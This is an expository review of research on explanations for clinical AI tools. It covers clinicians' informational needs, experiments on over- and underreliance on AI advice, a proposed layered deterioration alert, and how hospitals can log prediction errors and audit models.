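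The researchers judged the explanations by whether they matched the vital sign that later triggered the warning. A faithful explanation could fail this test, because the model made its prediction hours earlier and may have based it on something else. Half of the clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own understanding of the patient. That is a test of plausibility, so their approval is no evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly.

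Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen how reliable it is. This is plausible, and 11 of the 14 clinicians said that repeated use and good results would affect their trust. But the researchers interviewed each clinician only once, and none of the clinicians had used an AI-driven decision support tool, so they were predicting how they would feel later.

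*Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai and Lum, 2026) reports interviews held in 2025 with 27 nurses and clinicians at Singapore General Hospital. The hospital had used the model since 2023 to predict which surgical patients would die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. Staff still distrusted it, partly because they could not see what information went into it. They thought it could help with ambiguous cases, but said its general risk statements added little to their own judgement. They also didn't know what they were supposed to do when the risk was high or whose job it was to act, and an explanation of the score would not have told them.

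### What clinicians want to know about the tool

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with one stage of cancer would still suit someone at a different stage. They wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients it included and which patients the developers had left out.

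Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished treatment intended to cure them. Other researchers used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

Clinicians also wanted performance figures they could use. One pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 can still be a poor choice if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question. Another could work out what such figures meant but couldn't tell whether they were good enough. Participants suggested reporting false positives and false negatives at the threshold that matters for the decision.

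The clinicians and AI experts agreed that warnings should be specific, but not on how strict the software should be. Some AI experts wanted it to block its use on patients outside the intended group. A clinician replied that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, so the doctor should decide. Pop-up warnings were a possible compromise, but clinicians expected colleagues to tire of them. The AI experts admitted that developers without clinical training struggle to write useful warnings alone.

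Most of this information would not fit in an alert, so participants preferred a short summary inside the software, with more detail for those who want it. Two existing formats offer a starting point. The model card, introduced by Google, is a one- or two-page document that describes a model's training data, intended uses and performance, mainly for other developers. Model Facts adapts the idea for clinicians. It draws on the drug facts box, a short summary of a medicine's benefits and risks, and describes when and how to use a model's output and when not to.

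Mingels and colleagues filled in both formats for the same model, along with TRIPOD-AI, a reporting checklist for research papers on prediction models. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But the Model Facts example lacked details that they considered essential and that TRIPOD-AI covered better, namely the number of training patients, the criteria for including them and the balance between groups.

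The participants may have preferred a layout rather than a type of content, because the examples varied between bullet points, tables and running text. Everyone also saw the examples in the same order, which could have affected their preferences. Even if people like a format, they may not understand it. Mingels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers did not understand the Model Facts table of performance and validation results.

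In November, Mingels and Penders (2026) published a new analysis of the same 16 interviews, without adding participants. They found that clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. Clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. The analysis helps explain why technically complete documents can disappoint clinicians.

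### Watching clinicians use a prototype

Clinicians can't always describe what they need. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a Norwegian team developing software to predict cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from three-minute videos of infants. The developers first asked clinicians which explanations would make them trust the software, but the clinicians had trouble answering, even when shown mock-ups.

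The team then tried a prototype that gave only a risk figure. Three clinicians saw the figure for each infant after making their own decisions. The software gave the first infant a 1% risk, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked for an explanation. It also gave the second infant a 1% risk, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

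The developers found a way to answer her by watching the clinicians disagree. One clinician thought an infant showed signs of cerebral palsy, but her two colleagues did not. She replayed the same ten seconds of video three times, with almost no explanation, until they agreed. The developers therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for every five-second window, so that clinicians could go straight to the suspicious moments and judge for themselves.

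The software put the third infant's overall risk at 8%, with a rise near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist and decided that it was probably harmless without other signs. The eighth infant was a harder case, because the software predicted a 76% risk and the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again and carried out an additional movement assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

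Like a saliency map, the graph shows where to look but not what the model detected there, so a clinician might wrongly assume that the model also responded to the clenched fist. Sporsem and colleagues warn that this false sense of agreement could lead clinicians to rely too much on the software. Checking the video also takes time, which is easier to find in a planned assessment than during an emergency.

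The developers had expected clinicians to want technical explanations because they themselves wanted to know which patterns the model used before trusting it with infants. That was reasonable for people responsible for the software, but the clinicians needed something else. The study involved three clinicians, nine infants and one serious disagreement, so it supports watching people work more strongly than it supports using this particular graph.

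### How needs vary with the decision

| Situation | What clinicians asked for | What they found less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in intensive care | Main factors, recent changes, certainty | Similar patients, facts they already knew |
| Emergency triage | The few features that make this patient high-risk | Similar patients |
| Difficult diagnosis | Fuller explanations, similar past cases | Patients matched only by outcome |
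| Bed allocation or routine blood tests | Often just the prediction | Detailed explanations |
| Planned assessment of an infant | The moments in the video with higher risk | A technical account of the model |
| Assessment before surgery | Clear instructions, visible inputs, evidence of benefit | General statements of risk |

The time clinicians have explains much of the difference between these rows. Seeing records of similar patients may help a doctor who has an afternoon to think about a diagnosis, but it gets in the way when someone's heart may be about to stop. The stakes and difficulty of the task matter too. A nurse in Rahman and colleagues' study saw less need for an explanation when software suggests a bed than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease.

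Experience may also affect how much explanation clinicians need, but the evidence is limited. Rahman and colleagues suggest that junior clinicians need more explanation because they are still learning, while senior clinicians mainly want it when the software disagrees with them. Only two of their 14 participants mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations. Junior clinicians may also be less able to notice when an explanation is wrong, so giving them more explanation is not necessarily safer.

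### What small interview studies cannot establish

Interviews are good for uncovering needs that developers had not thought of, but much worse for showing how common those needs are. If a share p of clinicians have a need, the chance that n randomly chosen interviewees all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten such interviews would therefore miss a need shared by 20% of clinicians about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

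The interviewees were not a random sample either. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians and 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. The results may therefore leave out the clinicians with the least time to read an explanation.

Interviews also cannot show that giving clinicians what they ask for will improve their decisions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 people in which stating an AI system's overall accuracy made no difference to their decisions. Information about its performance on similar past cases did help, but participants did not report understanding the system any better, so asking them whether they understood it would have missed the benefit.

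### An alert in three layers

These findings are still enough to design a first version for testing. Suppose a hospital has a deterioration alert as accurate as the one tested at Stanford, and it goes off for a 74-year-old woman recovering from surgery. The first screen could contain four lines:

- High risk: about 1 in 5 patients with this alert need a rapid response call or ICU transfer in the next 6 to 18 hours.
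- Changes since 8 am: respiratory rate up from 18 to 28, oxygen up from 2 to 5 litres a minute.
- Missing: no blood results since yesterday morning.
- Next step: the nurse and doctor responsible for her see her now and agree on a plan.

The second line describes changes in the patient without claiming that they caused the alert. The hospital should present these changes as the model's reasons only if a technical team has confirmed that the explanation method is faithful. The last line should name the nurse and doctor, to avoid the confusion about responsibility that Thai and Lum found in Singapore.

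A clinician who wants more detail could open a second screen with the input values, the time of each measurement and a graph of the patient's vital signs. The graph could mark when the patient's score crossed the alert threshold, so that staff can look for what changed around that time. If the software lists the main factors behind the score, it should also show what the patient is being compared with, such as an average inpatient or the same patient yesterday. The screen could also show how often alerts were right for similar patients. This fits on one line, so it avoids the amount of reading that made similar cases unpopular in emergencies.

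The documentation would follow Model Facts, with the missing training details added. It would specify which patients the tool is for and which it excludes, and describe the hospitals, dates and number of patients in the training data. It would give local results as counts: about 20 of every 100 alerts are correct, and the tool flags about 20 of every 100 patients who deteriorate. It would also give the model's version, the date of its last check and the person who receives reports of wrong alerts.

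Before staff start using the tool, they need to learn that a patient without an alert is not necessarily at low risk. This warning cannot go in the alert itself, because nurses get no alert for the patients the tool misses. The hospital could also print this reminder at the top of the ward's patient list, where nurses see flagged and unflagged patients together.

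## Testing whether explanations improve clinical decisions

In medical imaging alone, researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. The results conflict, and many of the experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of the explanation.

### Three conditions to compare

The most informative design compares clinicians' decisions without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus an explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds.

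Researchers cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction unless they also test the prediction alone. In a study by Novak (2026), 30 readers from British hospitals examined head CT scans unaided and then, two weeks later, with software that lists abnormalities and marks them on the scan. The readers' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. They never saw the list without the marks, so the study cannot show how much of this change, if any, came from the marks.

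Researchers can assign each condition to a different group of clinicians or have the same clinicians work in all three. Separate groups may differ in skill by chance. Clinicians who work in every condition see the same cases repeatedly and get used to the software, so the order of the conditions should vary from person to person.

### Why total accuracy can hide harm

Researchers also need to report results separately for cases where the AI's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose clinicians decide on 100 cases and the AI is right in 80. Assume for simplicity that clinicians always reach the right answer when they override wrong advice and a wrong answer when they reject right advice.

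| | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90% of 80 = 72 | 95% of 80 = 76 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 50% of 20 = 10 | 30% of 20 = 6 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

The explanation made clinicians more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Decisions improved for four patients and worsened for four others, so total accuracy is 82% in both columns, and a study that reported only the total would show no effect. The harm outweighs the benefit if the AI's wrong advice is to send home people with brain haemorrhages.

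In general, if the AI is right in a share a of cases, and clinicians follow a share r of right advice and a share w of wrong advice, their accuracy is:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The result therefore depends on how often the AI is right in the test. If the same clinicians behaved the same way with an AI that was right in 60 of 100 cases, they would make 74 correct decisions with the prediction alone and 69 with the explanation. An explanation that persuades clinicians to follow the AI whether or not it is right can seem harmless or even helpful in a test with an accurate AI, but lead to more wrong decisions in a hospital where the AI is less accurate.

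Explaining an AI's prediction can make it more helpful when it is right and more harmful when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographed skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. When it was right, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation.

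Overall, people gained 7.7 points with the written explanation and 4.8 without it. The gain was larger with the explanation because the AI was wrong on only a sixth of the images. By the same calculation, people would do worse with the explanation than with the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

### Measuring reliance

A clinician who gives the same answer as the AI might have reached it without the AI's help. Researchers can check by asking clinicians for an answer before and after showing them the AI's advice. Keeping a wrong answer after seeing correct advice is underreliance, and switching from a correct answer to follow wrong advice is overreliance.

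A clinician can reject the AI's wrong advice and still give a wrong answer. This is common when there are many possible diagnoses, so the assumption in the 100-case example makes overriding the AI look more useful than it often is.

Overreliance is also harder to measure precisely than total accuracy, because only cases with wrong advice count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 50% to 70%, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many decisions on wrong advice:

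n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

If the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, each group has to make about 450 decisions in total. The real number is higher because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Many studies are far too small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and the median number of clinicians was 10.

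### What explanations add to the prediction

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared AI alone with AI plus an explanation. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They first saw each image with only the AI's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with an added explanation, which named a visual feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma or a harmless mole and marked where it was.

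With explanations, average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Dermatologists always saw the explanations in the second round, so practice could account for some of the gain, although Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. In the smaller of the study's two parts, with 25 dermatologists, the gain was similar in size but not statistically significant. The main accuracy figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether overreliance changed.

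In a study summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, and the small further gain from the map could be due to chance. When the map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

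Medical geneticists who saw saliency maps with an AI's predictions improved no more than those who saw the predictions alone. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, showed 31 geneticists photographs of children who had one of five genetic syndromes or none. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the group that received only predictions and by 3.1 points in the group that also received maps. With 18 people in one group and 13 in the other, the difference is weak evidence about which is better.

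Explanations of treatment advice have had less testing. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, then compared their choices with an expert panel's. The average difference was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when clinicians saw the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 when the software also listed the facts that had influenced its recommendation.

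The improvement from no AI to AI with explanations was statistically significant, but the improvements from no AI to AI without explanations, and from there to AI with explanations, were not. The study is therefore better evidence for showing clinicians a recommended dose together with reasons than for adding reasons to a dose they already see. He and colleagues had also adjusted the explanation method so that its output would agree with medical knowledge, which makes the reasons more plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model.

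Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the length of pregnancies from scans. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but the sonographers differed in how they responded to added explanations. The same explanation might help some of a hospital's staff and hinder others, like the 20 dermatologists who got worse.

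### Written reasoning from language models

Clinicians can read a language model's written reasons without learning to interpret a coloured map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with advice from the language model GPT-4, presented in one of three ways. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases, which included CT or MRI images.

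| Output | How often the AI was right | Accuracy gain over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

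Each range gives separate figures for cases with correct explanations and cases with faulty ones. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, its explanation was always faulty too, so there is only one figure for these cases.

The 12.2-point gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, but it was measured against radiologists working without AI. The advantage over an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation was 7.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2, and it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

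The outputs also differed in accuracy. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses, and that output was correct in 16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 for the brief output and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step output may have done better partly because its diagnoses were more accurate.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But when they kept only cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief output. Restricting the cases makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer cases and removes some in which the AI's advice could have made the most difference.

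Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the brief output. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong advice with either the reasoning or the brief output. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept correct advice.

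The list performed surprisingly badly, given that doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues think doctors may mistake five named options for a complete set and stop looking for a sixth. The list was also longer than the step-by-step reasoning, so length alone can't explain their difference in performance.

Written explanations helped primary care physicians less. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 of them to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that in the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine*, accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation.

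That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that written explanations reduce accuracy. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but this could be due to chance. The explanations did help the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. This could help them decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, but the experiment didn't give them that choice.

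In this experiment, one model made the prediction and a separate language model explained it. The language model tended to give reasons supporting the prediction even when it was wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad prediction. Malcom and Smith describe the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided.

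Predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and by 4.4 points with a saliency heatmap drawn over the chest X-ray. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These models cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, such as bones with the low density typical of old age. This could have helped clinicians notice the problem, but it did not reverse their loss of accuracy. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A highlighted bone, like the surgeon's ink in the skin-cancer example, is more useful to a developer than to a clinician treating a patient.

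Better heatmaps might not stop clinicians from relying too much on wrong AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced overreliance. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so the usual faults of automatic methods can't account for the result. In a separate eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

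In Sümer and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong, geneticists' confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with saliency maps and by 0.06 points without them. But their accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups. In a clinic, the extra doubt might lead a geneticist to order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

To test the effect of bad explanations, He and colleagues kept the AI's recommended insulin dose in 10 cases but shuffled the reasons so that they made no medical sense. They didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit of the AI's advice shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for less experienced clinicians.

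This is good evidence that clinicians take notice of explanations, because the dose stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of harm to patients, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who becomes less confident in the software after reading absurd reasons is reacting sensibly, even though this lowers the score.

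Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of 51 studies of medical images explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases with deliberately incorrect AI predictions. Two of the six reported that explanations made decisions safer, two that they made them less safe, one no effect and one mixed results. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, but this is an improvement only when the predictions being trusted are correct.

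### When clinicians reject right advice

Clinicians lose accuracy when they ignore the AI and it is right, although overreliance gets most of the attention. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from 10 countries, who looked for brain haemorrhages in 50 patients' head CT scans. They saw every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan.

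Underreliance did more damage than overreliance and was more common when participants were uncertain. Annotated advice reduced underreliance, particularly in difficult cases with a haemorrhage. Annotations suit this problem because a doctor who has missed a small bleed can look again at the marked place and see it. If the AI has missed the bleed, there is nothing to mark, so an annotation can't help in the same way.

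The trial appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives its main result as an odds ratio of 1.84, meaning that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with AI as without it. If a reader were right 80% of the time without AI, this would correspond to about 88% with it.

But that figure compares correct, annotated AI advice with no AI, so it doesn't show how much the annotations added to the prediction. It also excludes the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong. Yesil's headline credits the explanation with a gain that may have come largely from the prediction. For annotated versus plain predictions, Yesil reports only ratings of usefulness, which were slightly higher with annotations.

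How much harm underreliance does compared with overreliance also depends on how often the AI is right. The AI was right in 40 of 50 cases, so participants had four times as many chances to reject right advice as to follow wrong advice. If they had made both mistakes at the same rate, underreliance would have caused four times as many errors as overreliance. With a less accurate AI, overreliance could easily become the larger problem.

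*Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a broader set of simulations and also found that underreliance on AI was a bigger problem than overreliance. More than 300 medical professionals took part, across six kinds of diagnostic task, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. The participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. The AI's advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%.

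### Why the results differ

One reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment outside medicine by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people were better at resisting wrong AI advice when the explanation was simpler than the task or when they were paid for correct answers. On hard tasks, explanations as complicated as the task did not help. A mark on a CT scan can narrow a search through many images to one spot, while a heatmap over a cloudy lung leaves the doctor with almost as much to work out as before.

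Whether explanations help also depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the clinician. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians were right 11.5% of the time unaided, while the AI was right in about 79% of their cases. A physician who copied the AI would have done very well, so anything that made them hesitate to follow it could reduce their accuracy. Explanations are more likely to help when the clinician and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

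That low starting point also complicates Xu and colleagues' finding that physicians were resilient when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy barely fell, but it couldn't have fallen far because they were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a fairer comparison, and they relied on the AI more than the physicians did. In the insulin study, less experienced clinicians also gained more from good explanations and lost more from bad ones.

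Experience doesn't reliably protect clinicians from being misled by AI. Biased models misled the practising hospital clinicians in Jabbour's study. Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they benefited from explanations. In an earlier study by the same team, the benefit was greater for those who used skin magnification more often, so familiarity with the task may matter more than years in the job.

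Ud Din and colleagues think the kind of explanation matters too. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 37 used feature attributions, mostly as saliency maps, and the better-conducted ones found little benefit for accuracy. Results were more encouraging for explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases, or on medical concepts, such as recognisable parts of the anatomy.

There is little evidence for these alternatives. The most rigorous study of example-based explanations mainly measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, and its 118 participants were not medical experts. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists rated attributions poorly. In another, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with concept-based explanations. The two studies differed in too many ways to attribute their different results to the explanations alone.

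Both studies that reported safer decisions made clinicians weigh evidence before accepting the AI's answer. One gave 10 clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other gave 16 clinicians similar cases to compare with their own. This approach may work better than a heatmap because clinicians have to reach a judgement and can't just look at a highlighted area and agree.

More detail can make clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians made more accurate diagnoses with the simplest version of the AI's output than with versions that added information about the tumour's location and the model's confidence. Chanda and colleagues' earlier system displayed every explanation it generated, including doubtful ones, and did not produce a significant gain. In their newer study, they displayed only the explanation in which the model was most confident. The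 newer model was also more accurate and the dermatologists had fewer other tasks, so the shorter explanation was not the only change.

Timing may be another reason. Xu and colleagues showed some physicians the AI's answer from the start and others only after they had made a diagnosis. Final accuracy was about the same, but with written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of "deferential" physicians, those who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

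Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions helped most before doctors had formed their own ideas and did little afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence, because it would then correct more mistakes when the AI is right and cause more when it is wrong. A hospital's choice of when to show the advice should depend on the AI's accuracy and on how easily staff can undo a wrong decision.

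### From simulated cases to patients

Nearly all of these experiments used simulated cases. Participants in the skin studies saw only a photograph or magnified image, and couldn't examine the patient or read their history. Half of the images in Chanda and colleagues' study showed melanomas, but most lesions that dermatologists see are harmless. Participants who expect frequent cancers or AI mistakes may be more alert than a doctor near the end of a long shift.

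Ud Din and colleagues classified only four of the 51 imaging studies as tests in a real or nearly real clinical setting. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia, but did not change their diagnoses. In another, conducted across three centres, doctors graded narrowed neck arteries better when using AI with explanations. None of the 51 studies measured what happened to patients afterwards or whether clinicians learned over time when to trust the AI.

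Deterioration alerts need a different kind of test from scans because a single alert can't simply be counted as correct or incorrect. If a patient with a 1 in 5 risk stays well, the alert was not necessarily wrong. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to the existing alert and others to the same alert with a list of the main factors behind it. It could then compare how quickly staff reach patients who need urgent treatment and how much time they spend on those who don't.

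Outcomes alone would not show which patients needed treatment, because a good response to an alert may prevent deterioration. Independent clinicians would have to judge who needed treatment from the records available when the alert went off, without knowing whether the ward's alerts included explanations. The hospital should also count patients who deteriorated without an alert, because staff who come to trust the alerts with explanations may check less often on patients who aren't flagged.

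## Recording errors and grouping them into patterns

A hospital can investigate a wrong prediction only if it has kept the data the model used. Suppose a deterioration alert goes off at 3:15 am because a nurse typed a respiratory rate of 61 instead of 16, and she corrects the entry at 3:40. A week later, an engineer opens the patient's record, sees a rate of 16, and reruns the model, which gives a low score. The engineer can't explain the alert and may spend days looking for a fault in the model that doesn't exist.

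### What to save when a prediction looks wrong

The software therefore needs to store its own copy of what it received and what it did. A full record of the 3:15 alert would contain seven things.

| What to save | Example | What nobody can find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input, with times | Respiratory rate 61, entered at 3:10 | Whether a wrong, late or missing value caused the error |
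| Model version | Version 2.3, installed on 4 May | Whether an update introduced the fault, and whether the current version still has it |
| Threshold | 65 | Whether a reasonable score fell on the wrong side of the line |
| Output | Score of 71, alert sent at 3:15 | Whether the model was wrong or the software displayed its result wrongly |
| Explanation shown | "Main factor: respiratory rate" | Whether the explanation misled the nurse or helped her catch the error |
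| Action taken | Nurse recounted, no change in care | Whether staff followed the advice, and whether treatment could have changed the outcome |
| Later outcome | No deterioration within 18 hours | Whether events matched the prediction |

The last two belong together, because successful treatment can make a useful alert look false.

Software often resizes a scan or adjusts its brightness before the model processes it, so the exact input is the image as it reached the model. Liu and colleagues recommend a diagram that shows every processing step from the scanner to the model and includes a way to trace any data the software discarded.

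Hospitals have to record more information to trace errors made by language models. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that looks up patient data, hospital documents and medical literature before it answers. An error from such a system could come from the model or from an outdated document it retrieved, so the hospital has to save the retrieved text along with the question. It also has to save the unedited answer, because asking again may produce a different one.

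The hospital should save these records for every prediction, including those that nobody questions. Clinicians can't report an alert that never came, so a file of complaints will contain few of the patients the model missed. It also won't show how common an error is. Twelve complaints about patients with pacemakers would be alarming if the model had assessed 30 such patients, but much less so if it had assessed 3,000. If the software saves the technical details automatically, a clinician who suspects an error only has to add what seemed wrong and why.

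### What counts as an error

Liu and colleagues' definition of an algorithmic error, given earlier, covers both wrong answers and right answers reached through a flawed process. The wrong answers include outputs that fall short of the system's expected performance and outputs that could cause harm if nobody notices them in time. Liu and colleagues use the term "failure mode" for the tendency of errors to recur under particular conditions.

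Errors are hardest to record when the model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. If a model calls a mole cancerous because of the surgeon's ink, and the mole is cancerous, comparing the prediction with the biopsy won't reveal the error. Someone has to notice the ink, perhaps with the help of a saliency map, and then check how the model classifies harmless moles with ink.

An investigator can call a single risk score wrong if it came from a false input. Otherwise, the investigator has to compare predicted risk with actual outcomes in a group of similar patients.

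### The medical algorithmic audit

The medical algorithmic audit of Liu and colleagues is a procedure for finding failure modes before they harm patients, or at least before they harm many. It adapts Raji and colleagues' framework for AI in general and has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting materials, testing and reflection. Developers can carry out the audit, as can hospital staff who did not help build the system.

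The main example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, its developers trained it on more than 45,000 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital's emergency department. It detected 95.5% of fractures, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist in the study. It correctly cleared 99.5% of X-rays without a fracture, compared with 97% for the doctors. A hospital that saw only these figures would have had little reason to investigate the model further.

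In the scoping stage, the auditor writes down what the system is for and what benefits it should bring. The hip model was intended to detect fractures of the upper thigh bone. When it found one, the hospital would admit the patient under an orthopaedic team and book more imaging if necessary. The expected benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditor also lists any outcomes too serious to accept at all, comparable to a surgeon operating on the wrong limb.

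Mapping means following the patient's path before and after the prediction, and working out what could go wrong at each step and what would happen next. Engineers call this failure modes and effects analysis. It needs people who know the ward as well as people who know the software, because a developer may not realise, for example, that the emergency department discharges patients at night before a radiologist has seen their X-rays.

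The auditor then ranks the risks. The hip fracture audit scored each one from 1 to 4 for both severity and occurrence. A severity of 4 meant the failure could cause injury or death and an extreme loss of trust, while 1 meant no injury and no need for treatment. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. Some audits also score how easily staff would detect the failure. The hip fracture audit left this out because staff could not easily detect most of the risks, so nearly all would have had the same score.

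Engineers usually multiply the scores to get what they call a risk priority number:

risk priority = severity × occurrence

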